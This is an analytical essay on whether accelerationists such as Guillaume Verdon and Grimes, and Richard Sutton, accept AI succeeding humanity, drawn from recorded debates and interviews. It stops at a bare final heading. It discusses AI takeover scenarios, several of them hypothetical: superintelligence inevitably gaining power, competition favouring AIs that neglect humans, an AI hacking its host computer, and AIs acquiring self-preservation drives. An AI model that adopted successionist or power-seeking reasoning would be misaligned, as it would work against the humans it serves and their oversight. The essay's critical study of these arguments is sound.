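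Verdon could have rebutted the charge completely. The same discussion included a model statement for an accelerationist who really expected things to go well, in which the accelerationist predicts that AIs of almost any design will care about other sentient minds and promises to back off if convinced that this is false. One reader endorsed most of it and said his view depended on rejecting the orthogonality thesis. Verdon and Bayeslord make a similar prediction about consciousness, but they don't make the promise.

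### Banning technologies

Leahy opened about five minutes in by asking whether any technology should be banned. The chapter runs for 15 minutes. One viewer, who leaned towards e/acc on practical questions and disliked Leahy's style, complained that Verdon talked around the question for no good reason before agreeing that some technologies might have to be banned. Leahy and Verdon spent eight more minutes on leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades before governments removed it.

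At 28:57 Leahy raised a more extreme case. Space may be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable for now but doesn't have the lowest possible energy. If a small region dropped to the lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy every atom it reached. Leahy asked what we should do if somebody found a way to trigger this, and whether we should hide the method. Verdon responded by asking what we would do if there were dangerous aliens, against whom a civilisation that had held back its technology might be unable to defend itself.

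A viewer begged Leahy and Verdon to talk about AI. A commenter replied that they already were, because Leahy was describing a thought experiment of Bostrom's in which inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white and do good, some are grey and do both good and harm, and a black ball is an invention that destroys whichever civilisation makes it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it has no way of putting a ball back. Leahy worried that a civilisation that draws as fast as it can, without ever looking inside the urn, will eventually draw a black one.

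Verdon wanted to accelerate technology in general, so he made a real concession when he agreed that some technologies might be banned. But this is little evidence of his views on human survival. Someone who valued only the growth of civilisation would also ban a vacuum-collapsing device, because a destroyed civilisation can't grow.

### Why Leahy valued friendship

Leahy turned to values at 39:26, in a chapter MLST labels "Optimizing for growth vs value". According to the critical viewer, he argued that someone who cares about growth cannot care about anything else. Verdon asked how Leahy's own values could be anything other than growth. Leahy answered that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. When Verdon asked why he liked friendship, and suggested that evolution had hard-coded it in humans, Leahy told him he was confusing "is" with "ought".

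The distinction goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that you can't work out how things ought to be from facts about how they are alone. The viewer thought the accusation was unfair, since Verdon had only stated a cause. Making a causal claim isn't a mistake in itself, and evolution surely did play a part in making people like their friends. But it would be a mistake if Verdon meant the cause as a reason to rank growth above friendship. The same reasoning would count against his own enthusiasm for growth, which by his theory comes from the same process.

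The founding text of e/acc plainly moves from "is" to "ought". Verdon and Bayeslord describe what the universe favours, then say that e/acc should help it along. A reader who commented below the text imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declined, explaining the nitrogen cycle and saying it was the will of the universe that her body should feed younger living things. His science may be sound, but she still has no reason to refuse treatment.

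Calling growth the will of the universe also doesn't show that people should speed it up. If thermodynamics guarantees growth, a movement to promote it is unnecessary. If anxious people can slow growth down, as Verdon fears, then fast and slow growth are both physically possible, and advocates of fast growth still have to explain why it is better.

Leahy had his own view of where values come from. In MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), which collects footage from the day of the debate, he separates questions of taste from questions of knowledge and decision, and refers to Hume. He had similarly told Hotz that nobody has to prove which way of life is best. On this view, Leahy's liking for friendship needs no justification from physics and can't be refuted by it.

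### Should a maximiser of free energy want the vacuum to collapse?

Leahy and Verdon did not turn to AI until 1:02:29, and the chapter on it lasts five minutes. They then discussed war and whether anyone should publish the blueprints of an F-16 fighter jet. In the chapter on morality, which starts at 1:28:49, Leahy said that e/acc had turned out not to be about maximising entropy. Verdon said it was about maximising free energy, and Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

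The critical viewer called this bad faith, since Verdon obviously wanted no such thing. Another commenter thought Leahy had debated badly but defended the question. When people say they value something, we normally assume they'll make sensible exceptions. But Verdon had said he took his value from physics, and the exponent in the Crooks theorem is the amount of entropy produced, with no correction for them. A collapsing vacuum would dissipate an enormous amount of free energy.

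The discussion showed that some of Verdon's physics was imprecise. One reader objected that thermodynamic processes use up free energy rather than maximise it. The commenter agreed and suggested that Verdon must have meant the rate at which a civilisation dissipates free energy. Someone else asked how anyone could harness the energy from a vacuum collapse, since free energy is energy available for work.

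That last question points to Verdon's best reply. In the founding text, civilisations extract free energy and turn it into "utility" at larger and larger scales, which requires somebody to survive. The collapse would release its energy once and leave no civilisation behind. So it is a much better counterexample to pursuing the bare thermodynamic quantity than to pursuing the growth of civilisation, which is what Verdon mostly talks about.

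Leahy's example of a vacuum collapse wipes out machines along with people, so Verdon could reject it without revealing whether humans mattered to him. Leahy would have learned more by asking about a future in which machines spread through the galaxy, capture the light of a billion stars and last for billions of years, but no human is alive. This future does better than ours on free energy, growth and persistence, so a person who values only those things should prefer it.

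### Does the method refute every value?

Leahy's line of questioning can be written out as a procedure:

1. Ask your opponent what he values for its own sake.
2. Describe a world with as much of that as possible and nothing else.
3. Ask whether he wants that world.
4. If he says yes, he has accepted something that most of the audience will find monstrous. If he says no, he must value something else, and you can ask what it is and how much it counts.

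Leahy explained afterwards that he asks hypothetical questions to avoid wasting time. Before arguing about whether AI is dangerous, for instance, he asks whether his opponent would agree not to open-source it if it were. Some people he has debated say they would publish it anyway, so there is no point in showing them that it is dangerous. The weakness of this approach is that an evasive opponent can take twenty minutes to answer a yes-or-no question.

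The critical viewer objected that the method would refute anybody. If you like puppies and friendship, then presumably nobody will grow food because everyone will be busy cuddling puppies. If you want to stop AI, you should want humanity to go extinct, since that would stop it. An argument that works against every set of values doesn't show that anything is wrong with Verdon's.

Leahy's defender in the comments replied that stopping AI is a temporary means to an end. Bostrom has said that stopping AI forever would be a tragedy. Someone who wants a pause in order to protect people shouldn't be willing to kill them to get it. As the defender understood him, Verdon presented growth as a terminal value, the standard for judging what is good. The defender also cited Goodhart's law, usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, when a poor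 country starts using more energy, its people usually get warmer homes, hospitals and refrigerators, so energy use is a fair guide to how well they're living. But pushing energy use as high as it will go would end with machines covering the planet in solar panels, and energy use would no longer be a guide to how well people live.

I think the defender has the stronger argument, with one qualification. The puppies example doesn't trouble Leahy, who can refuse the foodless world because he also wants people to eat. Anyone with several values can answer this way. The method works only against someone who claims that only one thing is good, and he can escape by withdrawing the claim. So it tests whether someone has listed everything he values.

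The viewer complained that Leahy had assumed the point in dispute about AI. Leahy believes that a superintelligence will pursue one goal to the limit, and Verdon doesn't. If Leahy is right, the question about the vacuum is a fair picture of the danger. But Verdon could have conceded every philosophical point about growth and still denied that any machine was going to kill us, and Leahy spent little of the three hours showing him otherwise.

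### "You don't have a plan"

Leahy made his direct case for worrying late in the conversation, in a chapter on existential risks that starts at 2:32:50. He said that if you keep rolling dice with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death". He didn't claim to know when a particular machine would go wrong. According to the machine transcript, he also said that he cared about how civilisation looks after powerful technology in general, and that AI was only the most pressing case. He didn't trust civilisation's present institutions to do it.

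A civilisation's chance of long-term survival depends heavily on whether its risk of destroying itself falls over time. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries. If the risk starts at 1% a year but halves every ten years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. Leahy complained that accelerationists did not intend to reduce the risk.

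Verdon agreed that society should make policy and improve its institutions, but he thought it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. When Verdon didn't give him a date or a warning sign, Leahy shouted that Verdon didn't have a plan.

The critical viewer sided with Verdon and compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, a problem we can leave to people living in a very different world. One commenter compared it instead to a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, which we would start preparing for at once. Another noted that Mars can't currently support anyone, so even one person would be too many. In that version of the analogy, we are loading all of humanity onto the ship and planning to sort out the oxygen when we arrive.

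The viewer did better than Verdon in one respect, because he named a trigger for slowing down. He said we would need to slow down if somebody told an AI to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* and it hacked the computer it was running on instead. Whether that trigger is sensible is debatable, but naming one gives him a plan of sorts. Without a trigger, a person can keep saying "too early" until a catastrophic technology has already been invented.

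Verdon was still reasoning this way in 2026, when he compared cautious people to savers whose money is safe but doesn't grow because they keep it out of the stock market. The comparison works for losses you can recover from. But suppose an investor repeatedly bets everything she owns, with a 99% chance of doubling her money and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.98, yet after a hundred rounds there is a 63% chance that she has nothing. Leahy made the same point in the debate when he said that the world isn't "ergodic". An average over many gamblers tells you little about what will happen to one gambler who can't play again after going broke.

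### How modest was Verdon's position?

The blogger who had written harshly about Verdon in December took long, timestamped notes on the debate and came away liking him more. He thought, as Leahy did, that the two men had remarkably similar views of how the world works. But he found that Verdon switched back and forth between a modest position and a much bolder one, and kept saying "all we are saying is" before claims much milder than others he had made a few minutes earlier. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey, after a type of castle where people retreated from the courtyard to a fortified mound when attacked.

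In at least one exchange, by the blogger's account, the modest Verdon briefly but clearly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only terminal values. This was his most important concession, and it answered the question Leahy had been asking since the 39th minute. Leahy's method succeeded on its own terms, since Verdon took the fourth step and rejected a world of pure growth. The admission also clears Verdon of the crudest version of the charge, that he would trade away everything else for energy. But it doesn't show how much weight he gives his other values, or whether human survival is among them.

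Leahy's defender in the comments was less impressed and contrasted Verdon with Nick Land, the philosopher whose writings on capitalism inspired earlier accelerationists. Verdon and Bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The defender said Land had accepted that, under his philosophy, it is good if all humans die. Leahy apparently called Verdon a "Fisher-Price Nick Land", after the toy company. The defender thought Verdon held the same premises as Land but refused to consider their implications. That complaint would make little sense if Verdon had openly endorsed extinction.

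The blogger also described a third Verdon, the abusive one on Twitter, who stayed away from the debate and returned soon after it. Verdon said in 2026 that he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" and had deliberately taken the opposite extreme to the one then dominant in the Bay Area, whatever his own opinions were. He could publish a hundred short posts a day and reach far more people than with one careful post. If that explanation is true, his posts are poor evidence of what he believes about human survival, and his long recorded conversations are better evidence.

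### What Verdon has said since

Verdon gave a long interview in Berkeley in 2026 for the documentary *Machine God*. It appeared on Manifold as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, hosted by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who shares much of Verdon's outlook. A full transcript records both the questions and the answers.

Hsu asked Verdon what he says to people who are wedded to "this ape body" and feel that nothing could make up for the loss of humans, however much better their successors are. Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution selects for creatures that want to pass on their genes and ideas, and our ancestors wouldn't have got this far without that bias. But he said people have to step back and look at the whole competition, in which every group is trying to persist and all of them are made of the same rare and precious kind of matter. He wanted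 a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made from. He said he was interested in aligning human culture with the persistence of machines, as well as aligning machines with people. He then lost his train of thought and asked Hsu to remind him of the question.

Verdon gave Leahy the same kind of answer he gave about friendship. He explained why people care about human survival and stopped there, as if the explanation made the caring less binding. He didn't say whether the loss of humanity would be good or bad.

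Verdon gave a fuller answer a few minutes later. He said that humans who stay as they are would gradually become unfit and die out. Others would change their biology quickly, perhaps guided by AI, or merge with machines through wearable devices and implants. There would also be purely synthetic minds with no connection to humans. He said he was "at peace with all these paths happening" because nobody has the power to stop them, but that people could avoid causing unnecessary suffering along the way.

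Hsu tried again, saying that the people he had in mind might accept every one of these paths as long as the "little ape-like thing" didn't disappear, and that they wanted a veto if it did. Verdon answered with his slogan, "accelerate or die". He said our genes would go on changing even if we shut down every machine, so it isn't clear what preserving humanity would mean. His point is true over hundreds of thousands of years, but it doesn't help much with a danger that might arrive within decades. People can also accept that their distant descendants will look different and still object to humanity dying out.

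"Accelerate or die" also works against the people it is meant to encourage. Verdon reasons that groups which hold back will lose to groups which don't, and the same reasoning applies to AIs. If one population of AIs spends a little of its wealth on looking after humans and grows at 9% a year, while another spends nothing on them and grows at 10%, the second will be nearly a hundred times richer after five centuries. If competition decides everything, it favours the AIs that spend nothing on humans.

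Verdon's answer to this danger is symbiosis, in which humans and AIs depend on each other without either becoming a parasite. He expects trade to turn self-interest into something like altruism, as it does between people and companies. He also pointed out that AIs of the time had little or no interest in preserving themselves, and warned that if they acquire one, a human movement to unplug them could start the war it fears. Trade does protect people as long as they have something to sell, but Verdon didn't address what happens to people who have nothing left to sell, a problem Leahy had raised with Hotz.

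On Manifold, Verdon made bolder claims about value than any that viewers of the 2024 debate attribute to him. Hsu suggested judging a civilisation as visiting aliens might, by how much of its star's energy it captures, and remarked that this is quite a different goal from "ape happiness". When Hsu asked whether this was a fair account of what e/accs want, Verdon said, "Yeah, totally", and added that it doesn't mean leaving our brains behind. He also said that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, and that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of how likely we are to survive. Near the end, he gave his terminal value as a civilisation's total intelligence, "which to me is the ultimate good". He defined this as the power the civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt.

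He didn't keep to this consistently. When he discussed settling Mars, he preferred redesigning human genes to letting millions of settlers "suffer and die" until a few adapted. If only total intelligence matters, the settlers' suffering matters only where it reduces that total. So he still seems to value more than growth, as he had admitted to Leahy, even though his theory leaves this out.

On Verdon's theory alone, the place of humans depends on their efficiency. He praised the human brain because it runs on 20 watts, and he guessed that Mythos, a leading AI model made by Anthropic, needs something like a megawatt, 50,000 times as much. That makes brains well worth having for now, but Verdon's own company is working to remove this advantage. He expected to be proudest of creating a new kind of computer that yields 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. On his rough figures, that would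 bring the machine down to 100 watts, and a few more improvements would put it ahead of the brain.

Verdon was relaxed about his own survival. He said he would "absolutely" upload his mind to a computer if he could, but he didn't need his body, or even the program of his brain, to last forever. Leaving an imprint on culture and technology was enough. He passionately opposed a world government that would control all AI and tell people what to think, and said he would rather die than let that happen. Hotz had said nearly the same to Leahy. Verdon had softened a little on regulation and allowed that there might be a place for some of it, but he still thought it was best to have none until people understood how the technology works.

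Hsu, not Verdon, said in the interview that if an ape-like creature is still in charge in the far future, something has gone very badly wrong. Verdon didn't challenge the remark, and it fits his philosophy.

In 2026 Verdon approved of the process as a whole, which he called the source of everything good that we have, and argued against those who want to stop it. He kept saying that nobody can stop what is coming, which sounds like resignation, but a resigned person would stop it if he could. He treated the disappearance of unmodified humans as an acceptable part of the process, though he never called it desirable. That is enough to make him a successionist as the term is used here. His endorsement is conditional, since he wants the successors to be conscious and expects people who embrace technology to have a share in the future. Unlike most conditional endorsers, he believes the condition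 will be met without deliberate effort.

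## What did accelerationists say about human survival in the audio debates of 2023?

In 2023, when Verdon was still anonymous, he and Bayeslord argued about AI for hours at a time in live audio rooms on Twitter (now X). On human survival, they mostly told listeners that the predicted disaster wasn't coming. A guest, the musician Grimes, made the frankest remark about letting humans disappear when she said she used to be content with the idea, but nobody pursued the remark.

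### Fear, ridicule and regulation

*grimes v. e/acc*, a transcript by a volunteer who posts as kanzure, records Grimes's March 2023 conversation with the founders. It runs from the opening jokes to Bayeslord's suggestion that they hold another conversation, but the transcriber left some sentences unfinished and misheard others. Verdon appears as Beff.

Grimes began by saying that there wasn't much tension between them and that they differed mainly over rhetoric. She didn't want to give opinions on AI ethics because she felt she lacked the data. She complained that slogans saying it was futile to try to stop the train were frightening people at non-profits, who then pressed for government regulation, which the founders opposed. She had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to ask for regulation. She also thought that mocking Yudkowsky was unkind and led newcomers to read about doom, a subject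 on which far more has been written than on optimism.

Accelerationists called technological progress unstoppable. Their train slogan sounds like resignation, but a person can believe progress is unstoppable and still expect humans to be part of it.

Verdon didn't want to tone anything down. He said that doomer ideas left some people depressed or suicidal, and that ridicule could calm people. He also thought big companies would use the fear to get rules that shut out competitors. He said the future was "going to be awesome", and that physics and the basics of machine learning showed that forecasts of disaster were ridiculous. According to him, the scientists who worried that an atomic bomb might set the sky on fire did the math and found that it wouldn't.

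The comparison with the atomic bomb assumes that the disaster would be bad, since nobody building the bomb would have accepted setting the atmosphere on fire. It gives less support to the claim that AI won't cause a disaster. The physicists knew the relevant reactions and did their calculation before the test, while Verdon offered no equivalent calculation for AI. His opponents could use the same story to argue for waiting until there is one.

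Another speaker, Amjad (evidently Amjad Masad of the software company Replit), said that OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it, and the harm never came. He added that a model the size of GPT-3 had now been available for days and was running on laptops, and nothing had changed. Grimes answered that someone who wanted to kill her had shown up a year after her home address leaked. Her reply is a good one, because a few days without harm are little evidence about a danger that can take a year to appear. But both of them were discussing what people might do with AI, not machines that displace people.

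### What having children changed for Grimes

Grimes made her remark about extinction unprompted. People had been coming to her in a panic, some because they thought she could influence Elon Musk, the father of her children. She had also noticed party guests apologising before suggesting that researchers should understand what goes on inside their models. To show that she was not naturally pessimistic, she said that until she had kids she had thought "it doesn't matter if we die", and that she had pledged allegiance to the AI overlords. She said part of her thinks "as long as there's consciousness that's fine", then added, "But I want to fight for humans."

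She had previously endorsed a future without humans, provided that the machines replacing them were conscious. She would have accepted a galaxy of conscious machines with no people, but not a universe of unfeeling paperclip machines. She spoke about the consciousness condition in the present tense, so she may still have held some of that view, but she had stopped acting on it.

Becoming a parent changed whose side Grimes was on, though it gave her no new evidence about whether machines can be conscious or how likely they are to take over. Verdon later said he wanted a morality that ignores what minds are made of, and someone with that view could call her change a bias. But most of us think parents are right to care more about their own children than about equally happy strangers. You can side with humans in the same way, without believing that they are better than whatever might replace them.

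Grimes gave another reason, unrelated to parenthood. She said people were playing gods, and that most humans didn't know what was happening and hadn't consented to it. This counts against imposing a successor on humanity even if the successor would be conscious and happy. The founders could have answered that nobody consented to the printing press either. Grimes herself said later in the conversation that the press had done harm as well as good, and that society doesn't move forward unless some people impose changes on others. But the people who lost their living to the press had descendants who benefited by being able to read, while human extinction would leave no humans to benefit.

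### "AIs that work for humans"

Bayeslord began his reply with "I agree", probably referring to Grimes's closing appeal to be considerate to fellow humans. He said that builders of technology had a great responsibility and that nobody present would deny the need to consider risks. He didn't say whether conscious machines would make up for the loss of humanity, and Grimes didn't ask him. She went back to the tweets that were scaring people.

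Verdon saw nothing wrong with alignment work, which he considered part of building good tools that are predictable and do what we tell them. He said that he and his allies were probably more in favour of alignment than many doomers, and added, "We want AIs that work for humans." He objected to people who used the language of safety to gain power, and to schemes such as sabotaging chip factories in Taiwan or requiring a licence to use an advanced chip. He also argued that a language model represents humanity, so anyone who sees a monster in it must think humans are monsters.

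Taken at face value, Verdon's remark is incompatible with wanting humans replaced, since AIs can't work for people who no longer exist. It also fits badly with the e/acc founding text, which disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life. But he may have been thinking only of current language models, and a person can want a useful tool now and a successor in a century. Calling AI a tool also kept the founders away from Grimes's subject, because the question of whether AI would make a good heir doesn't arise if AI is only a tool.

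Bayeslord came closest to describing extinction when he summarised Yudkowsky's message, in which AI turns the universe into a "boring repetitive non-conscious structure" and humans have no hope. His own message was that humanity has a great capacity to overcome its challenges and that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. This again denies the prediction, while treating the predicted outcome as bad. But that outcome includes no conscious beings, so even the younger Grimes would have rejected it, and his objection doesn't show whether the founders cared about humans in particular.

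### "e/acc is substrate agnostic"

Near the end, Grimes suggested slowing AI slightly while speeding up human intelligence through genetic selection, brain-computer interfaces and better schools. One founder agreed that human enhancement was a massive opportunity. He wanted to accelerate every path by which consciousness and matter could spread through the stars, because "e/acc is substrate agnostic", meaning it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. He said capitalism would determine how much was invested in each path, with less going to the less useful ones.

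The transcriber attributes these words to Beff, but the speaker mentions Beff by name, so they may be Bayeslord's. They are usable as evidence about the movement but are poor evidence about Verdon himself.

The speaker valued consciousness in any material, which is close to the view Grimes had held before she had children. This isn't an endorsement of replacement, because he counted enhanced humans among the ways to reach the stars, and a person can be neutral between two materials without being content for one of them to disappear. But his view gives humans no priority, so if a dollar is more useful spent on machines than on people, it goes to the machines. Grimes disagreed with him here, though she had insisted all evening that they agreed on most things. She wanted to favour the human path because it was less risky and because she was on the side of humans.

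Grimes doubted that capitalism was intelligent, and Verdon replied that the same principle lies behind markets and evolution. She objected that life was not well assembled, since it had gone through six extinctions. Bayeslord began a sentence about fluctuations away from average growth, broke off, and, according to the transcript, said, "I don't think this is bad. This is great."

When Bayeslord, a founder of e/acc, called "this" great, he almost certainly meant his argument with Grimes, not mass extinction. Grimes responded that she is never really angry in a debate, and Bayeslord proposed holding another one. His unfinished sentence is more revealing, because he seems to have been about to say that extinctions are dips in a rising trend. That is roughly true of the number of species on Earth, which recovered after each disaster, although the trilobites died out permanently.

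### Nick Land, at second hand

Another of kanzure's transcripts, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, is easy to misread in a similar way. It covers a conversation the founders held with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shortly before the one with Grimes. Nobody asked whether replacing humans would be bad, but Amjad explained Nick Land's theory that capitalism is a process for producing artificial intelligence, that it might not work for humanity's benefit, and that we may have no place directing it. Andreessen added that on this view humans are capitalism's slaves and can't stop it. Some time later, he said of capitalism, "It's actually good."

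Between the two remarks, he talked at length about Marx and Lenin, and his praise was a reply to the idea that capitalism will collapse under its own contradictions. Without that context, the remarks together make him seem to welcome enslavement by a machine. He opened the conversation by saying he wanted faster growth because slow growth means missing gains in human welfare. He was describing Land's view of humanity, and he wasn't sure Land still held it.

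Single words in the transcript can also be unreliable. In the same conversation, Amjad appears to quote Peter Thiel as calling both AI and cryptocurrency communist, but Thiel's well-known line was that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. Either Amjad misspoke or the transcriber misheard him.

### Four hours with Liron Shapira

The founders also debated Nathan Labenz on a podcast published that March, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Two hours in, they discussed whether we are in the position of the Neanderthals before humans. Answering requires only a forecast about displacement, so a speaker could say yes with regret, or add that the world is better for having us in it. The chapter title gives the question but not the speakers' answers.

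In September 2023, Liron Shapira, who later started the show *Doom Debates*, had a longer argument with Verdon, Bayeslord and other accelerationists in an X Space. Shapira (2025) published the recording more than two years later as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, with a short description and a list of chapters, whose titles are the main guide to the argument. He writes that his opponents thought superintelligence was unlikely to disempower humanity, because that would be an exception to their rule that accelerating technology is always best for humanity. This account of their denial comes from an opponent who thinks doom extremely likely, but he still describes them as judging technology by what it does for humans.

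None of the debate's chapter titles mentions whether replacement would be bad, though someone may still have asked, since a question that takes half a minute rarely gets its own chapter. The debate started with whether an AI could rapidly improve itself and when a tool becomes an agent. Bayeslord joined about an hour in, and Verdon nine minutes later. With so many speakers, a summary of what "e/accs" think may not describe all of them.

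A chapter called "Galactic Resources vs. Human Extermination" looks the most promising, and the group spent almost 19 minutes on it. The title could refer to either of two opposite arguments. The first is Hotz's argument to Yudkowsky that machines with a galaxy to exploit have no reason to bother with us. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines would lose almost nothing by letting us keep it. The usual reply is that a machine needs some reason to give up even a tiny amount. Both sides of that dispute are predicting what machines will do. The second argument would endorse the extermination of humans as worth it for a civilisation spanning the galaxy. Shapira's description of his opponents fits the first much better.

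Another chapter concerns a 5% probability of doom by GPT-5, though its title doesn't identify whose estimate it was. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the recording came out, and no catastrophe had followed, but that is only weak evidence against the estimate. Someone who had thought a forecast of 5% and a forecast of zero equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only about 51 to 49.

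The last chapter is about why Shapira is "e/acc at heart". Since he also predicts doom, he presumably shares much of his opponents' enthusiasm for technology but makes an exception for superintelligence. If so, the September dispute was mainly about facts, whereas in 2026 Shapira debated a guest about succession itself.

In October 2023 Shapira held another live debate on Twitter, with the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope. According to Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope argued that alignment was already basically solved, and argued it well enough that Shapira updated his position. They first discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Pope's claim amounts to a strong denial that AI would push humans aside, because an AI that wants what we want has no reason to. It doesn't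 settle what we would ask for, since an AI that did whatever its owner wanted would have served Grimes equally well before and after she had children.

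## Why did Richard Sutton's 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel end in a disagreement over succession?

Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that AI, or humans enhanced by it, would inevitably take over from humanity as we know it. Patel accepted the forecast within two minutes, so their disagreement was over whether people should welcome their successors and how hard people should try to shape them.

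This was an interview rather than a staged debate, and Patel asked nearly all the questions. He had moderated Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky two years earlier, but this time he travelled to Edmonton to talk to Sutton himself. He published the episode, with a full transcript, as *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*.

Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. He and his collaborator Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize (MacPherson 2025, *AI's architect*).

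### The argument about language models

For most of the first 53 minutes, Sutton and Patel argued about whether large language models are a route to general intelligence. Sutton thinks they aren't, because a language model learns what a person would say, while an intelligent agent learns what the world will do by acting and seeing what happens. He said language models have no goal, and without a goal there is no right answer to learn from. Patel replied that imitating people could give a machine a good starting point for learning from experience, much as children first copy adults. Sutton denied that children learn by imitation, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In a follow-up, Patel wrote that imitation and learning from experience are complementary. Sutton has since put language models at roughly a quarter of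 intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Two of Sutton's technical views complicate what he went on to say about succession. He told Patel that an agent's reward is "arbitrary" and might be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, so he can't easily claim that a superintelligence would have good goals because it was intelligent. He also wants machines to learn from their own experience instead of from us. Such a machine would inherit less from humanity than a language model does, which makes it a little harder to think of as our child.

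### Is succession inevitable?

Patel raised the subject of succession himself, saying that Sutton's perspective differed from that of most people he had interviewed and that he wanted to hear it. His questions to Hotz had been about what machines would do to people. This invitation was open enough to draw out an opinion about value as well. Sutton began with a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
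2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton said these four things seemed "clear and sure to happen". Patel agreed with all four and with what they implied, so nobody tested the argument during the interview.

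The world has no consensus about how it should be run, but people can ban a technology without one. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be harder to give up because a country that broke the agreement might gain so much. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from about a decade before the interview, Sutton gave this as his reason for doubting that anyone could forbid it: "too much value, too many independent actors". He may be right, but his argument depends on rivals being unable to agree on even one ban when they might all fear the same thing, and that is less certain than their disagreement about politics.

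Sutton also campaigns against the kind of central authority that might prove him wrong. He told an audience in Singapore that "we just have to resist the calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He had good reasons, since he feared that such an authority would abuse its power. But there would be no need to resist central control of AI if it were impossible.

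Sutton has a stronger argument for expecting researchers to work out intelligence. In his slides, he argues that if people are biological machines, someone will eventually reverse-engineer them, and will then find improvements, because engineers have materials that evolution didn't. This is a good argument that human-level AI is possible, but not for when it will arrive. There is also little reason to think progress would stop at the human level. Patel had pointed out earlier in the interview that AlphaGo could beat any human Go player, and that its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time.

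The link between intelligence and power depends on what "intelligence" means. Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition, which is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Money and energy help with almost any goal, so something far better than us at achieving goals would probably be better at acquiring both. But it might acquire them for somebody else. A superintelligence that faithfully served a company would make the company's owners powerful, and a small number of humans would still be in charge.

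At a conference in Toronto in 2023, the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton that the historical record contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. Rifat describes the session in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Agüera y Arcas's claim is doubtful, since humans hunted the moa to extinction and helped to wipe out the dodo. We didn't intend to exterminate either bird, but a superintelligence might also exterminate us without intending to. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't undermine Sutton's forecast, because something can take power without killing those who had it before.

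The four steps could also each be likely without the conclusion being certain. If each has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. In his slides, Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He said it would "very probably, say 90%" happen eventually, and he didn't go higher partly because humanity might destroy itself first. In 2025 he didn't mention that possibility, and he called it "inevitable" that the machines would also take over, which is a much larger claim.

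Patel conceded less than he seemed to when he agreed with Sutton's conclusion, because it covers "digital intelligence or augmented humans". The conclusion would fit a world governed by people with computers in their brains or a world with no people. Sutton said the possibilities included both good and bad outcomes.

### Thinking positively about it

If Sutton had stopped there, he would have been a clear case of resignation. But he said he was also asking how we should feel about what was coming, and encouraged people to "think positively". The forecast doesn't require this. The computer scientist David Duvenaud expects AI to outcompete humans quietly in every corner of society, and calls that a danger, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*

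Sutton's first reason was that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves, so working out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. In his slides he ranked it with the discovery of evolution and the splitting of the atom, and noted that splitting the atom led to both atomic power and atomic bombs. Understanding intelligence would be a great success, but his own example shows that people can be proud of a discovery and still dread what somebody will do with it.

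Sutton then asked Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". He said that animals and plants replicate without understanding how they work, just as parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Machines are designed, and Sutton expects designed minds to design other minds, until replication may no longer be needed. He counts this shift from replication to design as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks we should be proud to have brought it about.

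But a transition can be enormous without being an improvement. Sutton thinks designed things are more valuable than replicators, or at least more interesting. That is his own judgment, not a fact about the universe. Verdon similarly treated what physics makes likely as what people ought to want.

Sutton's praise of design also depends on our understanding what we make, yet he believes the best AI will come from people designing as little as possible. His slides contrast designing a mind with "meta-design", in which engineers settle only the general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. He thinks meta-design has worked better in the long run. Engineers who worked this way would understand the learning procedure but, much like parents, would not necessarily understand what their creation had learned or come to want.

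At the end of the interview, Sutton said we could either say of the machines "they are our offspring and we should be proud of them" or say that they aren't us and be horrified. He found it odd that people feel so strongly about something that seemed to him a choice. People can make such a choice, as adoptive parents do when they decide to regard a child as their own, but deciding that a machine is family has no effect on how it will behave.

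### Nazis, Bolsheviks and children

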